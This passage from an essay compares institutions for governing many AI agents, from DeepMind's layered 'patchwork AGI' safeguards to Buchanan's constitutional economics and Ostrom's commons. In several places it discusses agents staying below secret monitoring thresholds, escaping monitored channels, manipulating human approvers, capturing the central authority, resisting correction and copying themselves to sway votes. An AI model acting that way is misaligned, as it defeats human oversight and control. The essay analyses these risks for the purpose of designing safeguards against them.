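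The second layer covers individual agents, because even a well-designed market would work poorly if nobody could stop its participants. An order to shut down an agent would also have to stop any work it had passed on to others. In the third layer, monitors would look for stable, closely connected clusters of agents that can suddenly solve much harder problems, which might be the first sign of a patchwork AGI. Some warning thresholds would be secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

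The last layer connects the market to human law. Courts can already hold a firm liable without working out which employee caused the harm, and Tomašev and colleagues think groups of agents could be held liable in a similar way. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Regulators would also prevent any owner or group of agents from gathering too much computing power.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a system might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can record what agents send each other but cannot easily interpret what happens inside a model. That advantage depends on the agents staying within the monitored channels. The market must be able to affect the outside world to be useful, but agents could escape through any connection to the outside. Requiring human approval for important actions would help, but agents might overwhelm or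 manipulate the people giving it. Many of the measures are still research problems.

The design also needs a central authority to keep the register of identities, certify the agents and order a halt. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture that authority and use it against everyone else. They call for accountable and incorruptible governors, but do not explain how to get them.

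### Three views of who writes the rules

Supporters of plural institutions draw on traditions that disagree about where rules should come from, and the market tradition is itself divided. *Comparative Ecology*, a companion to Miller and Drexler's 1988 paper, emphasises spontaneous order, meaning patterns that develop without anyone designing them. In the DeepMind proposal, before trade begins, designers set the charges, the entry requirements and the conditions for a halt. *Institutional AI* takes up DeepMind's call for such standards and also has designers write the rules, as a "governance graph" that sets out constraints on the agents.

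The commons tradition gives the users of a resource a large part in making its rules. Leibo and colleagues draw on Elinor Ostrom's work when they propose that communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, within limits set by wider society. The company that supplies the underlying model would maintain basic safeguards, so it could end up writing some of the most important rules for everybody.

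People who favour checks and balances care more about dividing power than about who first drafts a rule. Evans and colleagues would give different bodies different duties and let them challenge each other.

In the fishery, a market designer might put a price on each tonne of fish. Under the commons approach, the five owners would meet and agree on a quota. Under checks and balances, one body might set the quota, another inspect the boats and a third hear appeals. If the owners chose a quota so high that the fish would run out, the market designer could raise the price and the appeals body could strike the quota down. Under a pure commons approach, the owners would have to discover the mistake themselves, perhaps too late.

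People also disagree about when to intervene. As elsiejang1 notes, those who expect cooperation to evolve among competing agents have reason not to interfere too early, while DeepMind's researchers fear that a network could become dangerous before anybody notices. Another group, including the researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan, wants the people affected by AI systems to negotiate the norms those systems follow. Whoever builds the institutions will have real power, so on this view a good design also needs democratic consent.

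### Why many agents do not guarantee plural rule

Even if the forecast of many agents is right, the agents could all answer to one authority. Drexler says his services model is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. If AI speeds up AI research and one organisation owns the best research tools, it might pull far ahead of the rest. It could then own a huge variety of specialised services and still rule alone.

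Power can also become concentrated inside a network of agents. Hyland and colleagues warn that an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, could become a new monolith if it has unlimited information and authority. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow duties and having several check each other. A group of agents might also take power together. Tomašev and colleagues describe how a patchwork AGI, made up of many agents, could outcompete the rest of the market and use its resources to resist correction. They treat this forecast mainly as a reason to start work on safeguards.

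Good behaviour by each agent also does not guarantee good behaviour by the group. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that the alignment of individual Claude models did not automatically carry over to teams of the same model, apparently in part because responsibility became diffuse. Appointing one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared safety document restored alignment. The experiments covered only Claude models.

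A plural world also needs some way to stop its most dangerous member. Leibo and colleagues recognise that a powerful AI might manipulate or ignore the feedback that should restrain it. They call for decentralised feedback that grows stronger under such pressure, but do not say how to build it. Drexler more specifically proposes using advanced AI to build defences before dangerous agents arrive. Designers would test the defences in simulated contests that favour the attacker. Security services would then watch for threatening physical capabilities and block them, whatever the agents' goals. This might work if defenders have enough time and resources, but it involves large-scale surveillance and force, and Drexler leaves open who would control them and under what law.

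The number of agents and the number of authorities can therefore vary separately. A government could run a million agents under one command. If one system became far more capable than all others, people might still divide control over it, for example by requiring several independent bodies to approve its most important actions. That would work only while the system could not act without their approval.

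## Views between the two: a limited centre, or better agents rather than better rules

If people can divide control over one powerful system, they can also set up one supreme authority with a very narrow role. Several writers hold positions of this kind, between a ruler that decides everything and no ruler at all. Others think both camps pay too much attention to authority and too little to the character of the agents.

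### Where the two definitions meet

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, need not do much more than guarantee security, and the people living under it might hardly notice it. He warns against assuming that it would be as rigid and meddlesome as a large bureaucracy.

Theorists of polycentric order start from many centres, but most still require some rules that bind all of them. Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity: From Polanyi to Ostrom, and Beyond*, make such rules part of the definition. They count only peaceful forms of anarchy as polycentric, because in those the rules work even though nobody has a monopoly of force. Tarko (2015), in *Polycentric Governance*, adds that the common rules or norms should limit free riding and harmful spillovers.

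McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, requires only a shared stock of rules, norms and understandings, some of them informal, rather than a single legal system. This is close to Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code. But Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton only if it is detailed enough to coordinate the whole world towards goals, so a code that only required agents to keep their promises would probably not qualify.

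Much of the dispute is therefore about which powers the top level should hold. The two still differ over the final say on force, which even a minimal singleton keeps. Vincent Ostrom also thought that a polycentric order could organise itself only if people were free to set up new centres and leave old ones, had reasons to enforce the general rules, and had an orderly way to change them. A minimal singleton could let its inhabitants found as many communities as they liked, but they could not leave the singleton itself and could change its basic rules only if it agreed.

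### A centre that only protects

The economist James Buchanan offered a way to decide which powers a central authority should have. *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) divides the state's work between a protective state, which enforces rights that people have already agreed on, and a productive state, which supplies goods that people cannot easily buy for themselves. The Fraser Institute (2023) gives roads as an example of such goods.

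Buchanan imagines people who waste much of their effort on robbing one another and guarding against robbery. In Econlib's summary, they unanimously agree to disarm. They also define their rights, set the limits of the protective state, and choose the voting rules for the productive state. Econlib's *Limits of Liberty Reading Guide* (2019) places the protective state at this constitutional stage and the productive state after it. Coyne's *The Protective State* lists the protective functions as internal security, contract enforcement and defence against outside threats. These are the functions that a limited centre for AI agents would most plausibly hold.

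In the fishery, the five owners might agree that each agent may take 10 tonnes. A protective centre would inspect the catches and fine any agent that took more. If the owners also wanted a hatchery, they would pay for it through a separate body with its own voting rule. This division of roles gets harder to maintain when the stock falls and the quota has to be cut. A cut changes what each owner has a right to, so the decision should go back to the owners. But if they argue for too long the fish will run out, so the centre will have a reason to set the quota itself, which would mean managing the fishery as well as policing it.

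Buchanan also assumes that each person is free to refuse a bargain, but not that people bargain as equals. Econlib concludes that the others may have to buy off anyone who is better at plunder than at production. The owner of the strongest AI system could likewise demand large concessions in return for accepting limits. The reading guide cites a passage in which Buchanan describes how even slavery could arise from such a contract, because both sides would then spend less on attack and defence. A limited centre that every powerful party had accepted could therefore be stable but very unfair, especially to people who had nothing to bargain with.

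Coyne doubts that a protective state would stay within its limits. Its officials have to interpret rules that could not foresee every case, and they can change institutions without openly breaking any constraint. Power may drift towards the centre. The staff become skilled at coercion, and the state acquires the equipment for it. Coyne argues that all this happens because the protective state does its legitimate job. If so, constitutional limits may only postpone the loss of liberty, according to the Mercatus Center's discussion of *The Protective State*. For example, a centre that inspected every large computing facility for forbidden weapons research would have most of what it needed to look for political opponents.

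Vincent Ostrom similarly conjectured that a single centre in one area of life creates pressure for single centres in others, and that several centres in one area create pressure for several elsewhere, so the two arrangements coexist uneasily. These are arguments about what can happen, not how often it does. Some democracies have kept their police and armies under civilian control for generations. But they did so with courts, elections, a press and foreign rivals, and a single world authority would have no foreign rivals.

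### Different powers for different institutions

In November, the network scientist Andrea Baronchelli proposed dividing the top level itself. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) starts from Hobbes's idea that when representatives make an agreement within their authority, it binds the person they represent. An AI agent that buys a bicycle binds its owner in the same way. But when thousands of agents bargain with one another, they also settle on going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised.

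A person who loses out may not know it. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold things for 69 employees, some represented by a stronger model and some by a weaker one. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker. People with weaker agents rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did.

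Baronchelli thinks the most likely future has several sovereigns. A few platforms would each govern their own agents tightly, and nobody could settle disputes between the platforms. He would rather copy markets, where different institutions hold different powers. For instance, a stock exchange can suspend trading, while a competition authority investigates price-fixing and a court awards damages. His test is whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach an authority that can put it right.

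Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity over agents that act for users on Amazon's site shows what such a division could look like. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, suggests that the user's authorisation should determine on whose behalf an agent acts, and the platform's permission should determine where it may act. Neither the user nor the platform would have complete control. A scheme of divided powers also needs a procedure for deciding cases that neither clearly settles.

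The proposals differ mainly in what they would put at the top.

| Arrangement | Held at the top | Left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal singleton (Bostrom) | Final control of force, basic security | Most of daily life and the inhabitants' own goals |
| Protective state (Buchanan) | Enforcement of agreed rights and contracts, defence | Trade, and shared goods under separate voting rules |
| Divided powers (Baronchelli) | Disputes between platforms and remedies for harm, split among institutions | Each platform's handling of its own agents |
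| Polycentric order (Vincent Ostrom) | General rules and a way to change them, with no final enforcer | Most rule-making and enforcement |

### Agents that care about the others

All these arrangements take the agents' goals as given and are meant to restrain their behaviour. *Institutional AI* does this explicitly and treats the main task of alignment as changing the incentives that groups of agents face. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, reply that some losses remain however well the rules are designed. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design rules so that self-interested parties produce good results.

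A rule can depend only on what somebody can verify. Suppose that in poor seasons the fish left in the water grow by only a quarter instead of doubling, and that the agents can see which kind of season it is but no court can check. In a good season, each agent can take 10 tonnes and the stock returns to 100. In a poor one, each can take only 4, because 80 tonnes have to stay in the water. A fixed quota of 10 depletes the stock in poor seasons, and a quota of 4 wastes 30 tonnes in every good one. If the rule allows 10 tonnes only in good seasons, selfish agents will say that every season is good, whereas agents that cared about one another's catches would report the season honestly.

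Huang and colleagues call such agents prosocial. A prosocial agent maximises *u* + *λW*, where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is everybody's total payoff and *λ* is the weight it gives to that total (zero for a selfish agent). In Elinor Ostrom's game with two herders, overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour raises a herder's own payoff from 10 to 11 but cuts the total from 20 to 10. Restraint is therefore better for a prosocial herder if 10 + 20*λ* is more than 11 + 10*λ*, or *λ* is above 0.1. The threshold is the same if the other herder overgrazes, so in this game a small *λ* is enough to make restraint the better choice.

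*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves that selfish agents must lose some welfare if the rules treat situations that call for different actions as the same, and if in some of those situations the best outcome is never stable among selfish agents. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the second condition, so the theorem's importance depends on how common that condition is. Huang and colleagues accept that it fails where a contract can cover everything relevant, or where unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. The abstract for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference says that no "common" mechanism can remove the loss, where the May version said no "realistic" one.

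They also tested five language models in a prisoner's dilemma in which a contract could cover whether the players cooperated but not how much effort they made. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither instruction. The percentages are how often a pair reached the best joint outcome, averaged over the models.

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Contract enforced by code |
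|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise group payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

As expected, agents told to maximise the group's payoff almost always did. The middle row, for models given neither instruction, is more informative and fits the paper's thesis less well. These models rose from 9% to almost 90% once they could make an agreement, even an unenforced one. For these models, the agreement accounted for most of the improvement, and the prosocial instruction added only the last 11 to 13 points.

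A repeated fishing game supports the thesis better. The most prosocial groups caught about 120 units more in total than the least prosocial, while unenforced agreements added only about 30. Contracts enforced by code did not raise the total catch, and they lowered it when the fish regrew at a fixed rate. The agents had set the caps too low and seldom renegotiated them, so the result is more a failure to write good rules than evidence that good rules cannot work.

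Without special instructions, four of the five models gave little or no weight to the other player's payoff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* likewise reports that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they face only once. It adds that prosocial prompts and training help only when companies and users choose them. Companies and users may have little reason to do so, because selfish agents can exploit a prosocial one.

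Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can make the fishery collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before cooperating. But owners would have to open their systems to strangers, and somebody would have to confirm that the code shown was the code running, so even well-disposed agents would need an institution to vouch for them. It also matters whom an agent cares about, because sellers' agents that cared only about each other's profits would be well suited to forming a cartel.

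*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) traces the lack of cooperation to training that treats the world as a fixed source of feedback. Once such a system is in use, people and other agents adapt to it, so the past is no longer a good guide to the world it acts in. This is also a worry for the singleton plan, since the people a singleton governs would adapt to it too.

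### Reading a community's norms

Even an agent that cares about others may not know what a particular community expects of it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared the instructions people give an AI system to an incomplete contract. People fill gaps in their contracts by drawing on laws and customs, and Hadfield wants AI agents to have the same ability, which she calls normative competence. A competent agent notices what others penalise, works out which act caused the penalty, and predicts how they would judge a new act.

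Suppose an agent joins a fishery with a written quota of 10 tonnes. After a bad season, everyone has cut back to 8, and the other agents refuse to trade with anyone who still takes 10. A competent newcomer would notice this and take 8. But it might also notice that nobody inspects catches at night. Hadfield distinguishes competence from compliance, which means following the norms even when no penalty is likely. She also wants agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with violators, and to have recognised bodies they can consult when a norm is unclear.

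Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, use a fishing fleet to illustrate what happens to well-behaved agents when nobody enforces anything. A hundred boats hear a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, some because their captains do not want to hurt the animals and some because they fear a fine. The other ten carry on and come home with a full catch, and next time fewer boats may turn back. Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential, but they want equally serious investment in the conditions under which agents interact, because some agents will always have different values or none.

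This is a milder version of Bostrom's argument about evolution, with a more modest remedy. A harbourmaster who could fine the ten boats would be enough, even with no other powers. But the remedy fails if the ten can move to a harbour without fines, much as a tax in one country failed against competitors in another.

### Where the views part

Supporters of a limited centre and of polycentric rule might agree on nearly everything above and still expect different results, perhaps because they disagree about how far self-rule can scale. McGinnis reports Elinor Ostrom's conclusion that communities could probably sustain self-rule only within a wider system that has several ways of making decisions and resolving conflicts. Supporters of a limited centre would say this system needs a central authority at the top, while polycentrists would say it needs only more centres. Under either view, it remains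 unclear whether millions of fast-moving agents could govern themselves as a hundred fishers do at Alanya.

They may also disagree about when a centre does better. McGinnis lists failures that real polycentric systems are prone to, including poor coordination, entrenched inequality and so much complexity that people cannot tell whom to hold responsible. A centre might avoid some of these, but its own mistakes would affect everybody. The better choice may depend on how quickly a problem spreads and whether people can recover from a local failure.

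They differ more sharply over enforcement. Refusing to trade with an agent does it little harm unless it needs partners. To restrain the strongest agents, a protective centre would need more force than any of them. A polycentric order would need several weaker bodies to act together, perhaps at short notice, against an opponent that could offer some of them a separate deal.

Finally, they may disagree about whether many centres of power would last. In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies had grown from bands into states and then into international bodies. He also noted that cryptography might make some kinds of singleton harder to create. If he is right that a singleton is likely, the case for agreeing early on a limited centre is stronger. If several powers could instead hold each other in check indefinitely,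 creating such a centre would add an avoidable danger.

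## What constitutional economics says about choosing rules

Whether one body or several hold the highest authority, somebody has to choose the rules, often before anyone can tell whom they will favour. Constitutional economics studies this choice, treating a constitution as a bargain and judging a rule by whether everyone subject to it would have agreed to it before knowing what their own position would be. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock laid the field's foundations in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

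### Agreement before anyone knows who will win

The five fishing owners would struggle to agree on how to share this season's catch, because the owner of the largest boat wants shares in proportion to boat size and the owner of the smallest wants equal shares. They may agree more easily on a procedure for settling such disputes over the next thirty years. Boats wear out and businesses change hands, so each owner can expect to win some disputes and lose others. Each therefore has a selfish reason to want a procedure that treats a typical owner well. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the *Calculus*, Buchanan and Tullock compare people in this position to players who settle the rules of a game before they play.

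The philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) explains that Buchanan relied on real uncertainty instead. When a rule will apply to an indefinite number of future cases, even a selfish person is unsure what role they will play in each.

According to Econlib's review *Rules for Non-Radicals*, Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan argue in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people can agree on rules more readily than on particular outcomes. The review leaves open whether this makes unanimity a workable test of good rules. *Magna Carta Club*, a blog post by a lecturer on public choice, argues that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages, and cites the US Constitution as evidence.

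Buchanan and Tullock's argument applies only when the parties meet roughly as equals and nobody can predict a permanent winning coalition. A group that already dominates has no economic reason to give the others an equal say. Buchanan and Tullock thought some movement between groups would be enough to keep coalitions from becoming permanent.

The owners of AI agents might not meet this condition, because the owner of the strongest agent may already be well ahead. Better forecasting could also remove the uncertainty that makes agreement possible. If an agent can simulate thousands of seasons under each proposed procedure, its owner will know which one benefits them most and may refuse any other. Like Bostrom's point about promises to share, this is a reason to agree early, while leads are short and forecasts are poor.

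*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, a research agenda published in July 2026, applies Buchanan and Tullock's idea to agents that help run buildings. Because nobody can foresee every situation these agents will face, the agenda focuses on how to choose rules without knowing the future. It contrasts this with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which shapes one model's disposition during training. The agenda's rules would bind many different agents while they operate, whatever their dispositions. A verifier independent of the agents would check their actions against two tiers of rules, one harder to amend than the other.

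### How many members have to agree

The parties also have to choose how many of them, *k*, must consent to a decision. Buchanan and Tullock divide the cost each member expects from a voting rule into two parts.

One is the external cost, which is the harm a member suffers from decisions that go against their interests. It is highest when any single member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where anyone can order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, so the town spends far too much on streets. The external cost falls as *k* rises, and it is zero under unanimity because each member can veto anything harmful.

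The other part is the cost of reaching a decision, which rises with *k*. It rises slowly at first, because the others can replace a member who asks for too much. It rises much faster near unanimity, because each member's consent becomes indispensable and each can try to claim the whole gain from the agreement. The best *k* minimizes the sum of the two costs.

Suppose a group has ten members, the external cost is (10 − *k*)² and the decision cost is *k*². Their sum is lowest at *k* = 5, where its derivative, −2(10 − *k*) + 2*k*, is zero. If the members use AI agents that bargain at a quarter of the cost, the decision cost falls to *k*²/4 and the best *k* rises to 8.

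| Members who must agree (*k*) | External cost | Total with decision cost *k*² | Total with decision cost *k*²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 82 | 81.25 |
| 3 | 49 | 58 | 51.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 | 31.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 68 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 25 |

Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about majority rule, since there is no obvious reason for either cost to change abruptly at one half. But there is a practical reason to require more than half, because if five of ten members can decide, the other five can decide the opposite. Requiring six would avoid this and raise the total cost from 50 to 52.

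If bargaining took little time and effort, groups might be able to protect their members much better. Another chapter of the *Calculus*, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes that if decision costs became negligible, a rational person should always support unanimity. In the example, this happens once decision costs fall below about a nineteenth of their initial level. Questions that people now settle by majority might then need everyone's consent.

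The example assumes that AI reduces every part of the decision cost equally. Agents can exchange offers quickly, but a member can still hold out for the whole gain, and a clever agent may be better at it. It also assumes that the external cost stays the same. If AI cut the external cost to a quarter as well, the best *k* would return to 5. Groups of agents may also be much larger than groups of people, and a majority of 1,000 is harder to assemble than a majority of 100. The squared costs are invented, so only the direction of the change applies to real groups.

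A group can also use different rules for different decisions. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to demand near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and to accept less for ordinary public services. In some American towns, 20% of nearby property owners could block an exception to the zoning rules. That protected the neighbours fairly well without letting one stubborn owner hold out for a very large payment. A group can accept a smaller majority if its decisions have to treat everyone alike. The fishing owners might let three of the five cut the quota if the cut applied equally to all, but not if the three could cut only the other two owners' quotas.

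### A government that wants revenue

A good voting rule helps little if the government pursues its own interests. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Brennan and Buchanan consider the extreme case of a government that cares only about the money it can keep, which they call Leviathan after Hobbes's sovereign. Its surplus is *S* = *R* − *G*, where *R* is its revenue and *G* is what it must spend on public goods. If the constitution makes it spend a share *a* of revenue on these goods, the surplus is (1 − *a*)*R*. With revenue of 100 and a share of 0.7, the government keeps 30, and it can keep more only by raising more revenue. The foreword to *The Power to Tax* describes this as economists' standard model of monopoly, applied to taxation.

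Brennan and Buchanan expected competition between governments to restrain such a government. If people can move at no cost and no place has special advantages, a government that tries to keep a surplus loses its taxpayers to a cheaper one. Free movement can then partly replace written limits on taxation. But somebody has to guarantee this freedom, and they would give that task, along with the protective functions, to a central government.

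Competition works less well where a place has something people cannot get elsewhere, such as oil or sunny beaches, because the government can tax that advantage. A platform with most of the customers has a similar advantage over AI agents and can charge more. Owners can copy an agent to another platform almost at once, but its customers, reputation and records may stay behind. Rules that let agents take their reputations with them would strengthen the competition.

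Competition between governments can also prevent a useful public good from being provided. Brennan and Buchanan consider a good that benefits everyone in the country, including people who do not pay for it. If only local governments may provide it, and moving is free, any government that taxes people to pay for it loses them all, so no government taxes for it or provides it. Whether this is worse than the waste of a central Leviathan depends on the case. For AI agents, the public good might be a service that finds and stops dangerous agents. It would protect every platform, so a platform that charged its users for it could lose them to platforms that did not.

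### Sorting into communities and clubs

The idea that people can discipline governments by moving comes largely from Charles Tiebout, who later co-wrote the founding article on polycentric cities. Economists had pointed out that people understate how much they want a public good to avoid paying for it. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. For example, if lifeguards win higher wages, taxes rise in towns with beaches, and residents who care little for the beach may move if they would save more in tax than the move costs. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) describes how this process is supposed to drive out wasteful local governments, the way competition drives out inefficient firms, and how new communities may form if the existing ones suit nobody.

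*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which surveyed over 500 households, argues that a minority of well-informed movers can create enough pressure to benefit everyone. Most of Tiebout's other assumptions fit AI agents less well.

| Tiebout's assumption | Position of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Residents can move freely | Software moves easily, but customers and reputation may not |
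| Residents know what each community offers | Agents can compare terms quickly if platforms publish them |
| There are many communities | A few platforms may hold most of the market |
| Jobs do not tie anyone to a place | Agents have to go where their owners' business is |
| Communities do not affect one another | Fraud and faulty software can spread between platforms |
| Each community has a best size and aims for it | Platforms may gain from growing without limit |
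| Residents' preferences are fixed | Developers and owners can change them |

Tiebout accepted that important spillovers may justify some integration, and gave the FBI as an example of policing that towns could not handle alone.

Buchanan's theory of clubs covers goods that a group can share while excluding anyone who does not pay. Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) uses the example of a swimming pool. For AI agents, the good might be a fraud-detection service that costs 100 to run and gets slower as more members use it, so that each member loses 1 for every member in the group. With *n* members, each bears a cost of 100/*n* + *n*, which reaches its minimum of 20 at ten members. If a service with twice the capacity costs 160 and halves the delay, ten members would be worse off with it, at 21 each, but 18 members would bear only about 17.9 each. The group therefore has to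 choose its size and the service's capacity together.

*The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs'* shows that Buchanan regarded mobility as a source of inefficiency, although people often treat his clubs as a companion to Tiebout's towns. He relied more on small numbers and exclusion. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, explains that Buchanan expected members of small groups to adapt to one another and often to cooperate, while members of large groups would ignore their effect on others. Even small groups needed to be able to exclude free riders. A group of AI agents could do this by cancelling an agent's access, but only if the group could recognise the agent when it returned under another name.

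### When the voters are software

A country can count its voters because people cannot copy themselves, but owners can copy AI agents cheaply. Suppose ten owners have one agent each and every decision needs the consent of 80% of the agents. An owner who adds two copies has three votes out of 12. The other nine agents make up 75%, so this owner can block any decision. An owner who adds 35 copies has 36 votes out of 45, which is exactly 80%, and can pass anything alone. Under unanimity, the copies could not impose a decision on anyone, but each additional copy could hold out for payment.

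Using many false identities in this way is called a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or one for every 88 agents. That does not prove an attack, but it shows that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns of swarms in which every identity is valid on its own, so checking agents one at a time would not expose the swarm. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. It suggests identifying agents by their models, by statements from their operators or by money they have deposited, preferably without relying on a single registrar. But many owners use the same model, operators can lie, and deposits could give the rich more votes.

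Another reply is to count people instead of agents. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving each citizen one AI delegate, which would vote on every bill according to its owner's preferences. Copying a delegate would then gain no extra votes, as long as the state kept a reliable register of citizens. This would work less well among companies, because they can create subsidiaries.

A delegate may also misjudge what its owner wants. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that ordinary voting makes people's equality concrete and visible. It contrasts this with an AI system that weighs their preferences in ways they can hardly understand, so their consent may not be informed. Buchanan objected similarly to economists who claimed to know what others wanted. In an example Marciano quotes, smoke dirties a housewife's laundry, and Buchanan argues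 that any estimate of what she would pay for clean air is almost wholly arbitrary until she has to choose.

Treating the agents themselves as the contracting parties raises a harder problem. In this theory, agreement justifies a rule because the people who agree have interests and judgements of their own. A developer could train its agents to accept any constitution, and their unanimous consent would then show only that the training had worked. Upbringing and advertising also shape human preferences, but nobody can rewrite a whole electorate's preferences just before a vote. Competition may also select the agents' preferences without anyone intending it, much as Bostrom feared. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) treats AI agents as replicating units selected for accurate prediction and profit.

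An experiment suggests that agents may also fail to choose the rules that work best. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that language-model agents wrote for themselves with rules found by an outside search process. In one game where agents contributed to a common fund, the search produced a rule that agents should spend a token to punish anyone who had given less than 10. The agents' own rule required them to give at least 1% of their wealth and provided for automatic corrections, but nothing in the simulation carried these out. The paper concludes that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. Another possible explanation is that developers train these models to be agreeable. Either way, the agents did not behave like Buchanan's rational parties, who would accept penalties on themselves in return for penalties on everyone else.

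In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) try to keep authority with people while letting agents do much of the legislating. Agents with different owners vote on working rules, such as budgets and deadlines, and write them as code on a public blockchain. Humans write the founding rules, which no agent can change, and set the terms on which the system evaluates agents. Every agent can be traced to a responsible human, who bears its penalties. Ruan and Zhang expect good collective behaviour if most owners are reasonable. But reasonable agents could still be outnumbered if the other owners make more copies of theirs.

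A group's rules may also harm people outside it. All ten agents in a market might agree to raise prices, and only their customers would lose. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock say a group should expand as long as the spillovers from those left out exceed the extra time and effort of deciding with them included. That would often mean giving human customers a vote, or at least a veto over some decisions. But the customers cannot insist on this if the agents write the constitution without them.

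### One ruler or many

A defender of the singleton could cite *The Costs of Decision-Making*, where Buchanan and Tullock write that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if reaching decisions is the only cost. If people could easily identify the common good and ensure that the dictator stayed benevolent, giving it all the power might be rational. An aligned sovereign system is an attempt to provide that assurance. Buchanan and Tullock argue against dictatorship on the ground that people's interests differ, so anyone who might disagree with the dictator has reason to refuse to give it power.

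Anyone unsure of a ruler's goals would want to limit its powers in advance. Brennan and Buchanan's *The Power to Tax* presents its analysis, in the summary chapter, as support for "some appropriately designed set of limits" on government. They thought written limits mattered most for the central government, because people can leave a town more easily than a country. They would give it a narrow tax base that could pay for protection but not much else. An AI ruler might similarly get a fixed computing budget, large enough to inspect the fishing fleet but not to run it.

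Several rulers also need limits, because they can collude. If every platform charged the same high fee, agents would gain nothing by moving. Brennan and Buchanan describe how a central government could organise such a cartel by collecting taxes for the local governments and sharing out the money. They wanted the constitution to forbid agreements on common tax rates. Having many small governments also makes collusion harder, but it raises administrative costs and leaves more spillovers between them. In an essay on American federalism, the economist Richard Wagner concludes that a federal system can promote or impair liberty, depending largely on its constitutional structure.

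Brennan and Buchanan assumed that constitutional rules would remain binding once people adopted them. In a later essay for Liberty Fund, Brennan raised a question about how Buchanan's work treats the difference between the demand for rules and their supply. The theory explains well why people would want to limit a superintelligent ruler or a cartel of platforms, but it gives them little reason to expect either to obey.

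## What the study of human commons shows

Some communities, however, have obeyed their own rules for centuries. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the best-known attempt to explain how. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University had found references to nearly 5,000 studies of shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, by researchers in different disciplines who rarely cited each other. She examined a small number closely, relying on researchers who had done long fieldwork and recorded both the rules and the results.

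She deliberately chose simple cases, as a biologist picks a simple organism in which a process is easy to see. Each case involved 50 to 15,000 people in one country who depended heavily on a scarce but renewable resource. The users could seriously harm each other but not outsiders.

### A pasture that lasted

In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, families own their fields and gardens but share the summer pastures, the forests and the irrigation system. In 1483 the villagers signed articles to regulate the shared land. Under a rule from 1517, nobody may send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. The villagers were still enforcing that rule when the anthropologist Robert Netting wrote about them in the 1970s.

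The rule is easy to check. The villagers already count the cows going up the mountain, because the count determines how much cheese each family receives. A local official fines anyone who exceeds the quota and keeps half of the fine. For timber, a forester marks the trees that are ready, and teams from the households cut them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks. The households then draw lots for the stacks, so nobody has much reason to make one stack bigger than another.

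Membership was closed, so an outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the pasture unless the existing members agreed. The villagers also kept their numbers down through late marriage, celibacy, long gaps between births and emigration.

### A fishery that filled up

The fishers of Mawelle, in southern Sri Lanka, also had good rules, but they lost control of who could join. Most of them worked half-mile nets from a beach with room for only two nets at a time. The best catches came at dawn, so the fishers rotated the nets in a fixed order that gave each a turn at the best times and places. The anthropologist Paul Alexander never saw a dispute about this order in his two years there, although three men were murdered in that time.

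Between 20 and 30 nets would have been enough for the beach. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets a share earned 1/160 of the annual catch. If a fisher died and his two sons split his share, each received 1/320. But if one of the sons joined in building a new net, the total rose to 168 shares and each brother had a full one, which earned 1/168. Every family could make the same calculation.

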